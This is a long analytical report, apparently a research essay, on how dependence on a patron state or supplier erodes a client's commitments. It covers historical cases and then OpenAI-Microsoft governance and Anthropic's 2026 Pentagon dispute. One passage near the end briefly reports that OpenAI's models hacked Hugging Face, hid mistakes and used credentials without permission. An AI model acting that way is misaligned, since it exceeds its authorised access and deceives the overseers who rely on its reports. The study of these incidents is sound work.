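This is a strong defence of Finland's foreign policy, but a weaker one of what happened at home. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* argues that the Soviet Union retreated when Finns set limits, that Finns set them far too rarely, and that refusing the agreement with the Soviet trade bloc would probably have had little consequence. That may be too confident, because Finnish leaders presumably refused where they expected to get away with it, so their successes don't show that they could have refused everywhere. Moscow also set a real condition in 1973, when, according to *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation?*,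 it accepted the EEC agreement only if Kekkonen stayed in office, and parliament extended his term by four years without an election.

Caution abroad probably did help Finland stay independent. It's much harder to believe that Finland's independence required new schoolbooks.

### Exporters with a stake in Germany

A patron can also affect a client's policy by changing who has influence there. Hirschman's book on trade, the source of the Bulgarian figures, describes how this could happen in south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany paid more than the world price for crops, but it paid into accounts that the sellers' countries could use only to buy German goods. Farmers and merchants came to rely on a buyer whose prices nobody else would match, and importers had to buy German goods to use up the balances. As the trade grew, more people stood to lose from a quarrel with Germany and had good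 reason to press their own governments for friendly relations, so Germany didn't have to ask those governments for anything.

Local people helped build this trade. Gross's *Export Empire* describes how German businessmen and academics worked with Croatians, Serbians and others through trade fairs, chambers of commerce and educational exchanges. This work began soon after the First World War and built on traditions from the 1890s, so the influence can't all have been a Nazi plan.

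The strongest evidence against Hirschman's account comes from German records of foreign-exchange balances for 1938 to 1940. In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) used them to show that German trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the adjusted figures show a regional pattern similar to that of 1913. *Economic Relations between the Third Reich and Yugoslavia, 1933-1941*, a Cambridge thesis, also questions whether trade was mainly a tool of German foreign policy.

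These findings make a deliberate German scheme less likely, but exporters could still have influenced policy without one. Bulgarian tobacco growers who sold to Germany because other markets had closed had as much reason to want good relations with it as growers whom Germany had attracted with high prices.

Yugoslavia is a bigger problem for the theory. Germany was its main trading partner, yet army officers overthrew the government in March 1941, two days after it joined Germany's alliance. Germany invaded in April. Whatever exporters wanted, they couldn't stop the officers, who thought the country was giving up its independence.

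### Moon's two models

In *The Foreign Policy of the Dependent State* (1983), the political scientist Bruce Moon tested whether slow influence of this kind explains more than bargaining does. In the bargaining model, a weak government makes its own decisions, and the patron sways them with rewards and punishments. In the dependency model, long and close ties with the patron distort the client's society and politics, which shapes how its leaders decide.

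If the bargaining model is right, governments should change their votes at the United Nations when their aid changes. If the dependency model is right, their votes should stay fairly steady and be more closely related to their overall ties to the patron than to aid alone.

Moon compared the votes of 88 less-developed countries with their ties to the United States. Countries that received more American aid voted with the United States more often, but votes were generally much more strongly linked to treaties, trade, arms sales and consultations. Each country's votes were also much steadier over time than we would expect from bargaining, and were only weakly related to changes in aid.

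*Consensus or compliance?* (Moon, 1985) found that countries sometimes changed their position, mostly when their leadership changed. The method made this pattern harder to detect. When a new leader took over during a UN session, Moon counted the whole session under whichever leader had been in power for most of the votes, which blurred the difference between the two. Moon called the usual relationship "constrained consensus", meaning that the client's leaders largely agree with the patron, but dependence has limited what they are likely to think.

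Steady votes could also come from sincere agreement or a constant fear of losing aid. Moon's results are good evidence that the United States wasn't buying votes year by year, but they can't show whether dependency or fear kept the votes steady.

Richardson's study of trade and UN votes, *Political Compliance and U.S. Trade Dominance* (1976), points more towards bargaining than towards a change in leaders' outlook. Countries that depended on American trade agreed with the United States more than others did, but only on votes where the United States and the Soviet Union were opposed. If dependence had changed their leaders' whole outlook, they should have agreed more on other subjects too. But leaders who were sincerely anti-communist would also have voted this way.

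New leaders are also not always an alternative to outside influence. In Finland in 1958, Soviet pressure helped to decide who governed.

### Egypt's debts

Egypt in the 1870s shows how debt can limit a government's choices. The country formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, but its ruler, the khedive Ismail, governed it largely as his own and borrowed heavily in Europe. He defaulted in April 1876. *Bankruptcy and Financial Control in Egypt* (2024) recounts that an international commission, the Caisse de la Dette Publique, was set up on 2 May to pay the foreign debts.

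The Victorian Web reproduces an account from the period that puts Egypt's debt at about £80 million and its yearly revenue at £10.5 million:

| Yearly spending | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| General administration | £1.3 million |
| The ruler's household | £0.6 million |
| Tribute to the Ottoman sultan | £0.7 million |
| Army | £0.7 million |
| Debt payments (the remainder) | £7.2 million |

Debt payments took 69 percent of revenue. If a bad harvest had then cut revenue by a tenth, to £9.45 million, and the payments had stayed the same, the government would have had £2.25 million left instead of £3.3 million, almost a third less. It would have had to shrink the army or the administration even if no creditor cared about either.

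The government could hardly have raised taxes instead. According to the same account, taxes already exceeded what the land could yield, and peasants were borrowing to pay them. Lutsky's *Modern History of the Arab Countries* (1969), a Marxist history hostile to the creditors, adds that peasants sold their crops before harvest for a half or a third of their value.

Egypt's creditors wanted more than payment, which is the obvious objection to using this case. In 1878 Ismail had to accept a foreign inquiry, and British and French commissioners joined his cabinet. According to the Rothschild Archive, one of them, Charles Rivers Wilson, became finance minister and sought a loan secured on the ruling family's estates, about a fifth of Egypt's farmland. In 1879 Ismail appointed an Egyptian cabinet with its own repayment plan, which suited the country's elites. Britain and France had the sultan dismiss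 Ismail that June in favour of his son Tawfiq, who was easier to manage, according to the reference series Country Studies.

Britain and France were also rivals for influence in Egypt, which controlled the land around the Suez Canal. But they might have removed Ismail solely to protect the bondholders from his plan. Only the first two years, before foreigners joined the cabinet, provide reasonably clear evidence of the effect of debt alone.

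In July 1880 a new law limited the Egyptian government to spending half of its revenue. On the earlier figures, half would have been £5.25 million, compared with the £3.3 million it had before. The settlement may therefore have given the government more to spend, even as foreign control of its finances grew.

How people respond to foreign creditors depends on more than the share of revenue the creditors take. Savage reports that a European-run debt administration at one point controlled about 27 percent of Ottoman revenue. That arrangement lasted, while foreign control of Egypt's finances led to an uprising and a British invasion in 1882. Egypt's heavier burden may be part of the reason, but Savage stresses that foreign control had more local support in the Ottoman Empire.

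### Telling influence from agreement

Different evidence is needed for each kind of influence:

| How policy shifts | Evidence of influence | Evidence of agreement or another cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The client guesses what the patron wants | Private papers discuss the patron's likely reaction, and leaders privately prefer another policy | Leaders held the same view before they depended on the patron |
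| The patron's supporters gain influence inside the client | People who profit from the relationship want the policy, while similar people who don't profit oppose it | Support is just as strong among people with nothing to gain |
| Debt limits what the client can afford | Policy changes as payments rise or revenue falls, and changes back after debt relief | The government makes the same choice when it has money to spare |

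Private papers are probably the best of these. Paasikivi, who designed Finland's friendly policy towards Moscow, wrote in his diary in 1946, "We will have to tolerate lies and deception". Without the diaries, he might look like a sincere friend of the Soviet Union. But he expected them to be published after his death, so even they may not be completely candid. Finland's president and the Soviet ambassador tried to stop their publication in the 1980s. The diaries were published anyway, and the Soviet Union only protested.

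Checking whether a policy changes after the dependence ends can miss the effect of that dependence, because habits can last longer than the threat that created them. In January 1991, with the Soviet Union close to collapse, Finland's president, Mauno Koivisto, still called Lithuania's struggle for independence an internal Soviet matter, while Sweden's foreign minister wrote to Moscow to express regret over the violence in Lithuania. Finland didn't apply to join NATO until 2022. Some Finnish leaders had spent their whole careers being careful about Moscow, and by then many of them may have sincerely believed in that caution.

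## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for longer than any other leading AI developer has relied on a compute supplier. Their private dealings are also unusually well documented, because Elon Musk sued both companies. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. In his 2024 lawsuit, he accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business with Microsoft's help. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, executives testified under oath, and many of their emails and text messages became public.

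The court never decided whether Musk was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Most of the witnesses had something to defend, so the emails and texts are better evidence than what the people who wrote them later told the court about them.

### What each side got

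According to Quartz, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and gave it discounts on computing early on. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the court that a research lab needed so much money because "if there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

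OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. By 2023 Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Even without exclusivity, OpenAI couldn't easily have switched providers, since few companies could have built it a supercomputer. OpenAI therefore clearly depended on Microsoft in 2022 and 2023, so the answer to the test's first question is yes for those years.

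In return, Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's technology. From 2020 it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early language model. The 2023 agreement gave it exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and let it place 20 of its engineers inside the company. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that this made one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. That is much closer to a patron's oversight of a client state than anything in Anthropic's published contracts. Microsoft also aimed for a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Fortune (2023) described OpenAI as "lending the company to Microsoft" until OpenAI had repaid the money.

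Under one clause, Microsoft's licence lasted only until OpenAI declared that it had reached its stated goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, keep its most powerful models from its largest investor.

It's unclear how firm that limit was. Musk's lawyer said in court that the 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to cover AGI, but OpenAI (2025) presented rights to models after AGI as new in October 2025. OpenAI's account of its own licence is probably more reliable, although the 2023 agreement may have given Microsoft some access without the right to sell the results.

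### The merger veto of 2019

Microsoft's investment put another OpenAI promise at risk. OpenAI's charter said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, the company would stop competing and help the rival. During the 2019 negotiations Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger.

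The story comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 and quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026). Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until a colleague confirmed it to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

The merger veto is the episode in this partnership that comes closest to erosion by dependence. The veto Microsoft wanted conflicted with the promise, and OpenAI's only reason to grant it was to get the deal. But OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging with it. It also hadn't received the $1 billion yet, so most of its dependence was still to come.

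Accounts differ on whether OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to back the lab, but Windows Central reported that Microsoft's executives had worried OpenAI might go to Amazon. If Amazon would have paid as much without asking for a veto, OpenAI gave up part of its promise when it didn't have to. The evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI had that alternative, so this report reaches no verdict on the episode.

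### Microsoft's fear of becoming IBM

Microsoft, too, worried about depending on its partner. In April 2022, as the company prepared to invest the further $10 billion, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an email that he didn't want Microsoft to end up like IBM, with OpenAI in the role Microsoft once had. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computers in the early 1980s, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

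Nadella told the court that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In another email from 2022, he complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion on the partnership the next year. He wrote that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny", as quoted in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, a report on the trial.

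The 2023 agreement looks like a response to this fear. With a broad licence and its own engineers inside OpenAI, Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed or left. In a podcast interview, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". He said in court that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft's position wouldn't disappear if OpenAI imploded.

Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, which probably made it less willing to cut off OpenAI's compute, since that would have harmed its own products. But fear of this dependence also led Microsoft to acquire rights that let it act without OpenAI's agreement. It began acquiring them before the 2023 deal.

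### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review of a model before its first release or its use in a product. This was an early safety commitment by both companies, made when no law required it.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had cleared the model and without users knowing what they were talking to. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, says that Microsoft went ahead after OpenAI had advised against the test. By November a public test was under way and users were complaining about the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI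 in India*.

Microsoft's account has changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be true, but it doesn't establish what users were testing in late 2022. A spokesman later told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests hadn't involved GPT-4, but Microsoft has since confirmed that they did. In its statement to the British government, Microsoft named GPT-4 as a model that the joint board had reviewed, but didn't mention that it had tested the model on the public first.

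OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to oversee the company, found out by chance when an employee took one of the directors, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. "It just was kind of completely ignored," Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine.

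It is unclear how much OpenAI's leaders knew at the time. Madhyamam reports that nobody told them about the test, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against it. Perhaps lower-level staff gave that advice, or perhaps the leaders knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had carried it out.

The test doesn't seem to have done much harm. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, was more concerned about the precedent. She told the court that OpenAI needed good safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably", according to BitcoinWorld's *Inside OpenAI's safety crisis*.

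Four of the five questions have clear answers. OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and Microsoft wanted to test the model before the review was complete. Microsoft tested it without clearance, and the commitment failed in practice although its text didn't change. On the fifth question, Bing users in India probably wouldn't have encountered an uncleared GPT-4 if Microsoft hadn't decided to show it to them. Microsoft therefore bypassed OpenAI, much as President Carter bypassed Pakistan over the French reprocessing plant.

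Compute played little direct role. Microsoft needed only a working copy of the model and a product to put it in, and it didn't threaten to withhold chips. A developer that rents compute from ten suppliers is just as exposed if one of them also has the right to use the developer's unreleased models.

OpenAI's silence afterwards may have been anticipatory compliance, since it was hoping for $10 billion from Microsoft at the time and had an obvious reason not to make trouble. But McCauley also testified that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, so he may have left out an embarrassing test without any influence from Microsoft. Without a message or a witness to show that someone kept quiet for Microsoft's sake, there isn't enough evidence for a verdict on the silence.

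There is also evidence that OpenAI tried to avoid safety reviews on its own initiative. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which Musk's lawyer alleged OpenAI had released without a review (Piedmont Exedra). The testimony does not suggest that Microsoft asked OpenAI to skip the review.

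### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft had no seat on the board, and Nadella said he had no warning. Helen Toner, who voted for the removal, confirmed that the board had taken no advice from Microsoft or any other investor, according to Lopatto's live account of the trial (2026).

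Microsoft acted within a day. Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the company's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers on Monday morning. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* describes the message, which became public in the lawsuit. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to anyone else who wanted to leave. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave en masse. Altman returned five days after the firing, and three of the four directors who had removed him resigned.

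Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. In her account, the offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with no employees.

Nadella described the offer as a rescue. He said employees were already planning to quit, and he didn't want them to start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court. He called the board's conduct "amateur city" and said he couldn't get a straight answer about why it had fired Altman.

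Both accounts can be true, because Nadella was explaining his motive and Toner the effect on the board. Hers is plausible because AI researchers can't do much without compute, and Microsoft already ran the machines OpenAI's researchers were using. A start-up founded by Altman would first have had to find its own compute. Google could have hired many of OpenAI's best people, but probably not the whole staff at once with their work largely intact. Neither Nadella nor Toner seems to have made this argument in court.

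Microsoft then influenced who joined the new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the following March. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones.

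### Whether safety was the issue

The board didn't mention safety when it publicly explained Altman's removal. Nadella suspected jealousy or poor communication, and said of the search for new directors, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever, who voted for the removal, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. None of this suggests a dispute over a particular model.

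But several of the people involved regarded Altman's honesty as a safety issue in itself. Sutskever wrote that his behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Fortune (2025) reports that the firing was initially attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, particularly on safety. The India test was one of the incidents that had worried the directors. McCauley told the court that the board could oversee the company only if it could trust what the company told it, and that the board had lost that trust.

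The directors seem to have removed Altman because they didn't believe him, and this mattered for safety because only they could make OpenAI keep its promises. This is a weaker claim than the popular account, in which a safety-minded board tried to stop a dangerous model and Microsoft prevented it.

The weaker claim makes the test harder to apply. OpenAI clearly depended on Microsoft, but Microsoft wanted to keep Altman and the staff together, and the evidence doesn't show that it wanted less testing or faster releases. No written safety commitment changed that week, but the board that could enforce those commitments did. McCauley had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that structure failed within days. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, although the board now has a safety committee chaired by Zico Kolter,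 a safety specialist.

It's also possible that Altman would have returned without Microsoft's help. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house on the day of the firing, and his employees supported him for their own reasons. Because the answers to the second, fourth and fifth questions are all in doubt, this report doesn't decide whether the episode was a case of erosion.

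The episode does show that a supplier can help decide who governs a developer, as the Soviet Union did in Finland in 1958. Both cases are complicated by the fact that someone else also wanted the change. President Kekkonen himself disliked the Finnish coalition, and Altman wanted new directors at least as much as Nadella did.

Toner testified that, during that week, the board discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive. If the merger veto from 2019 was still in force, Microsoft could also have blocked the merger.

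### Three new agreements

OpenAI and Microsoft have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025. The sources for the changes in the table are SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's October 2025 statement and its later announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained or kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Freedom to use other cloud suppliers | The right to match rivals' offers to supply compute |
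| October 2025 | An end to that right; more freedom to work with other companies | Rights to models until 2032, even after AGI; $250 billion of new Azure orders; freedom to pursue AGI itself |
| April 2026 | Freedom to sell all its products through any cloud; a cap on its payments to Microsoft | Payments until 2030 regardless of technical progress; first release of new products on Azure |

OpenAI had already signed deals with Amazon and Google before April 2026 (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). By the concentration index, it now has about three effective suppliers, up from one. Microsoft still has a licence, though no longer an exclusive one, and in September 2026 it was selling GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model (Constantin 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*).

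The AGI clause lost most of its force in these negotiations. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the models even after a confirmed declaration, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI didn't define the guardrails in its announcement. The April 2026 agreement also removed the link between AGI and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

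It was reasonable for Microsoft to want the panel as an outside check, because OpenAI stood to save a great deal of money by declaring AGI early. Extending the licence past AGI is harder to defend on those grounds. If OpenAI builds a model it considers too dangerous to share, it now has a weaker contractual basis for withholding that model from Microsoft.

There isn't enough evidence to say whether OpenAI conceded this because it needed Microsoft's compute. It still needed a lot of it, but in the same agreement Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. That support was valuable to OpenAI whoever owned its chips. The trial in Musk's case revealed little about the bargaining, because the judge limited questions about the 2025 restructuring on the grounds that it happened after the lawsuit began. The AGI clause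 was also more a limit on a licence than a promise to the public. Still, the limit weakened while OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was falling.

### Safety practice as dependence fell

If dependence on Microsoft had been holding back OpenAI's safety work, that work should have improved after January 2025, when OpenAI became free to buy compute elsewhere. Its safety record before then looks poor. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to its new superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that it got between one and two percent. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better chips for products that made money, which OpenAI disputes. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both the superalignment team and Campbell's team, which studied readiness for AGI.

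Microsoft may have contributed to this indirectly. OpenAI had to divide limited compute between research and customers, and Microsoft was keen on revenue. In early 2023 Nadella texted Altman that "sooner is best" for offering paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and a couple of weeks later he asked how many people had signed up. Campbell testified that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization" during her time there.

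But a text message about subscriptions isn't a demand to take chips away from safety researchers. Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told the team's leader that the 20 percent had never been realistic. A developer with its own data centres could have made the same promise to attract researchers and broken it just as easily. The superalignment case therefore doesn't show that Microsoft weakened OpenAI's safety commitments.

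Toner did see one improvement during the years of greatest dependence. Lopatto reports her saying that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She left in November 2023, when OpenAI still depended on Azure.

The clearest signs of change since then date from the summer of 2026, more than a year after OpenAI became free to use other clouds, and have more obvious causes than that freedom. In June the US government was to approve customers for a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one by one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) describes a formal process that OpenAI introduced in September for investigating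 and reporting worrying behaviour by its models.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also joined the nonprofit's board that month. An agreement with California's attorney general had required OpenAI to add another director who didn't also sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's governance, notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline.

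OpenAI might have held back from some of these steps if Microsoft had still been its only supplier and had objected to them. But there is no sign that Microsoft objected. It had little reason to, since it sells the same models to its own customers and would share the embarrassment if they misbehaved. OpenAI's declining dependence on Microsoft probably explains little of the change in its safety practice. It has had more effect on where OpenAI can buy compute and sell its models.

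## Anthropic, its suppliers and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic has several compute suppliers, whereas OpenAI had a single patron in the years when it was most dependent. The hardest test of Anthropic's safety commitments so far came from a customer, the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War). In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by forbidding every military contractor to do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so the order could have cut Anthropic off from nearly all its compute.

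### The demand and the two refusals

Anthropic sued in two courts. The fullest account of the facts, most of which are undisputed, is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

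That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. The second argument is about current models, so Anthropic could later allow such weapons without contradicting itself.

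Anthropic may also have been slightly flexible in its refusals. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael presented this as a demand for "an approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

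On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied both that Claude was a danger to national security and that it was essential.

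Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the ban on contractors a little over an hour later.

### How the ban could have reached Anthropic's compute

As a customer, the Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic, so any serious pressure had to come through other companies. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, about half of one percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* put at about $19 billion in early March.

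Hegseth's order barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. Taken literally, it would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between their military contracts and Anthropic. A company that chose the military would have had to stop renting chips to Anthropic and stop selling Claude to its cloud customers. Sales through the three companies' marketplaces made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue.

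The United States had done something similar to South Korea in 1975, when it pressed Canada and France so that South Korea would have no alternative supplier. Having several suppliers protects a client from a dispute with one of them, but not from someone who can give orders to them all. The concentration index does not capture this because it treats suppliers as independent. Under an order like Hegseth's, Anthropic's effective number of suppliers is close to one.

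The order had no basis in law. Government lawyers conceded this in court, and argued that Hegseth therefore couldn't have meant what he wrote. But companies may still obey an unlawful order if they are afraid to test it. The Northern District of California noted that the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company that lost a bid would find it hard to prove that this was the reason.

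Some customers reacted before anyone enforced anything. Law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

In early March the department also formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two federal laws. These designations were much narrower than Hegseth's order. Four technology trade bodies explain in a brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026) that a designation under one of the laws covers what a contractor uses to perform a government contract. Amazon couldn't use Claude to perform Pentagon contracts, but it could still rent chips to Anthropic.

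### What the suppliers did

Amazon had a great deal to lose if the ban held, because it had invested in Anthropic and Anthropic was the largest user of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. But Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, citing two people who were briefed on the meeting.

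Other investors were also quiet in public, but their silence is hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute. Another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

They were more active in private. According to Reuters, Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy and other major investors and partners, and some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. The investors mainly wanted to avoid a ban that covered all Pentagon contractors. Several were annoyed with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

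This was some pressure, but it seems to have been mostly about Amodei's manner. Some investors thought he couldn't visibly give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stand. Still, an investor who asks for "a solution" may not mind much which side gives way. We also don't know what Jassy said to Amodei, and that conversation matters more than the others because Jassy controls chips.

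On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, told the department in a letter that it was "concerned" about the use of a supply-chain designation in a procurement dispute, but didn't name Anthropic. Less than two weeks later the council and three other trade bodies applied to support Anthropic in court. In their April brief, the Industry Trade Associations said members faced a "compliance crisis" because they had built Claude into products they sold to the government. The associations were therefore defending their members' business as well as Anthropic's. A trade body also lets a company object without signing its name, which may have suited Amazon and Nvidia.

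The cloud companies kept serving Anthropic's other customers. Microsoft said in early March that its lawyers had concluded it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Defense Department, and Google and Amazon took much the same position. Microsoft also filed its own brief supporting Anthropic in the California case. The three companies' marketplaces brought in almost as large a share of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 as in 2025, so they hadn't stopped selling Claude. In May SpaceX, another large military contractor, began renting Anthropic a data centre.

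None of Anthropic's suppliers had to make the choice that Hegseth's order implied, because Lin suspended the order on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth posted it. If the courts had let it stand, Amazon would have had to weigh its military business and its standing with the administration against its investment in Anthropic, which was worth far more than most companies. We can't tell from Amazon's behaviour in March which it would have chosen.

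### Whether the refusals held

Anthropic kept both refusals and went on negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here", but the two sides did not reach an agreement. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

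Anthropic never gave permission for the two prohibited uses, but we can't rule out that someone in the military used Claude for them. The prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it.

OpenAI took over some of the work. On 27 February it reached its own agreement for classified use, which Altman said also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence officials had told Anthropic that such prohibitions were unnecessary because the law already forbade both uses. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". If Altman was right, the Pentagon could accept the substance of Anthropic's position and mainly objected to a supplier setting the limits. Amodei's view implies that OpenAI had promised less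 than it claimed. Which of them was right probably depends on who decides what counts as lawful under OpenAI's contract.

For the government's pressure, the verdict is that Anthropic refused. Hegseth made an explicit threat, Anthropic knew that it extended to the department's partners, and it kept both commitments. On the wider demand for "all lawful uses", it complied in part, since it had offered to drop most of its other restrictions. It made that offer during ordinary negotiations, and there is no sign that a supplier asked for it. (Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause training that February, but the Pentagon wasn't asking about that.)

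Anthropic depended on its suppliers, and they had reason to want the dispute to end, but there is no evidence that any of them asked it to abandon either refusal or threatened its access to compute. The case therefore gets no verdict on supplier influence, and it should not be counted as an example of a developer standing up to its suppliers.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

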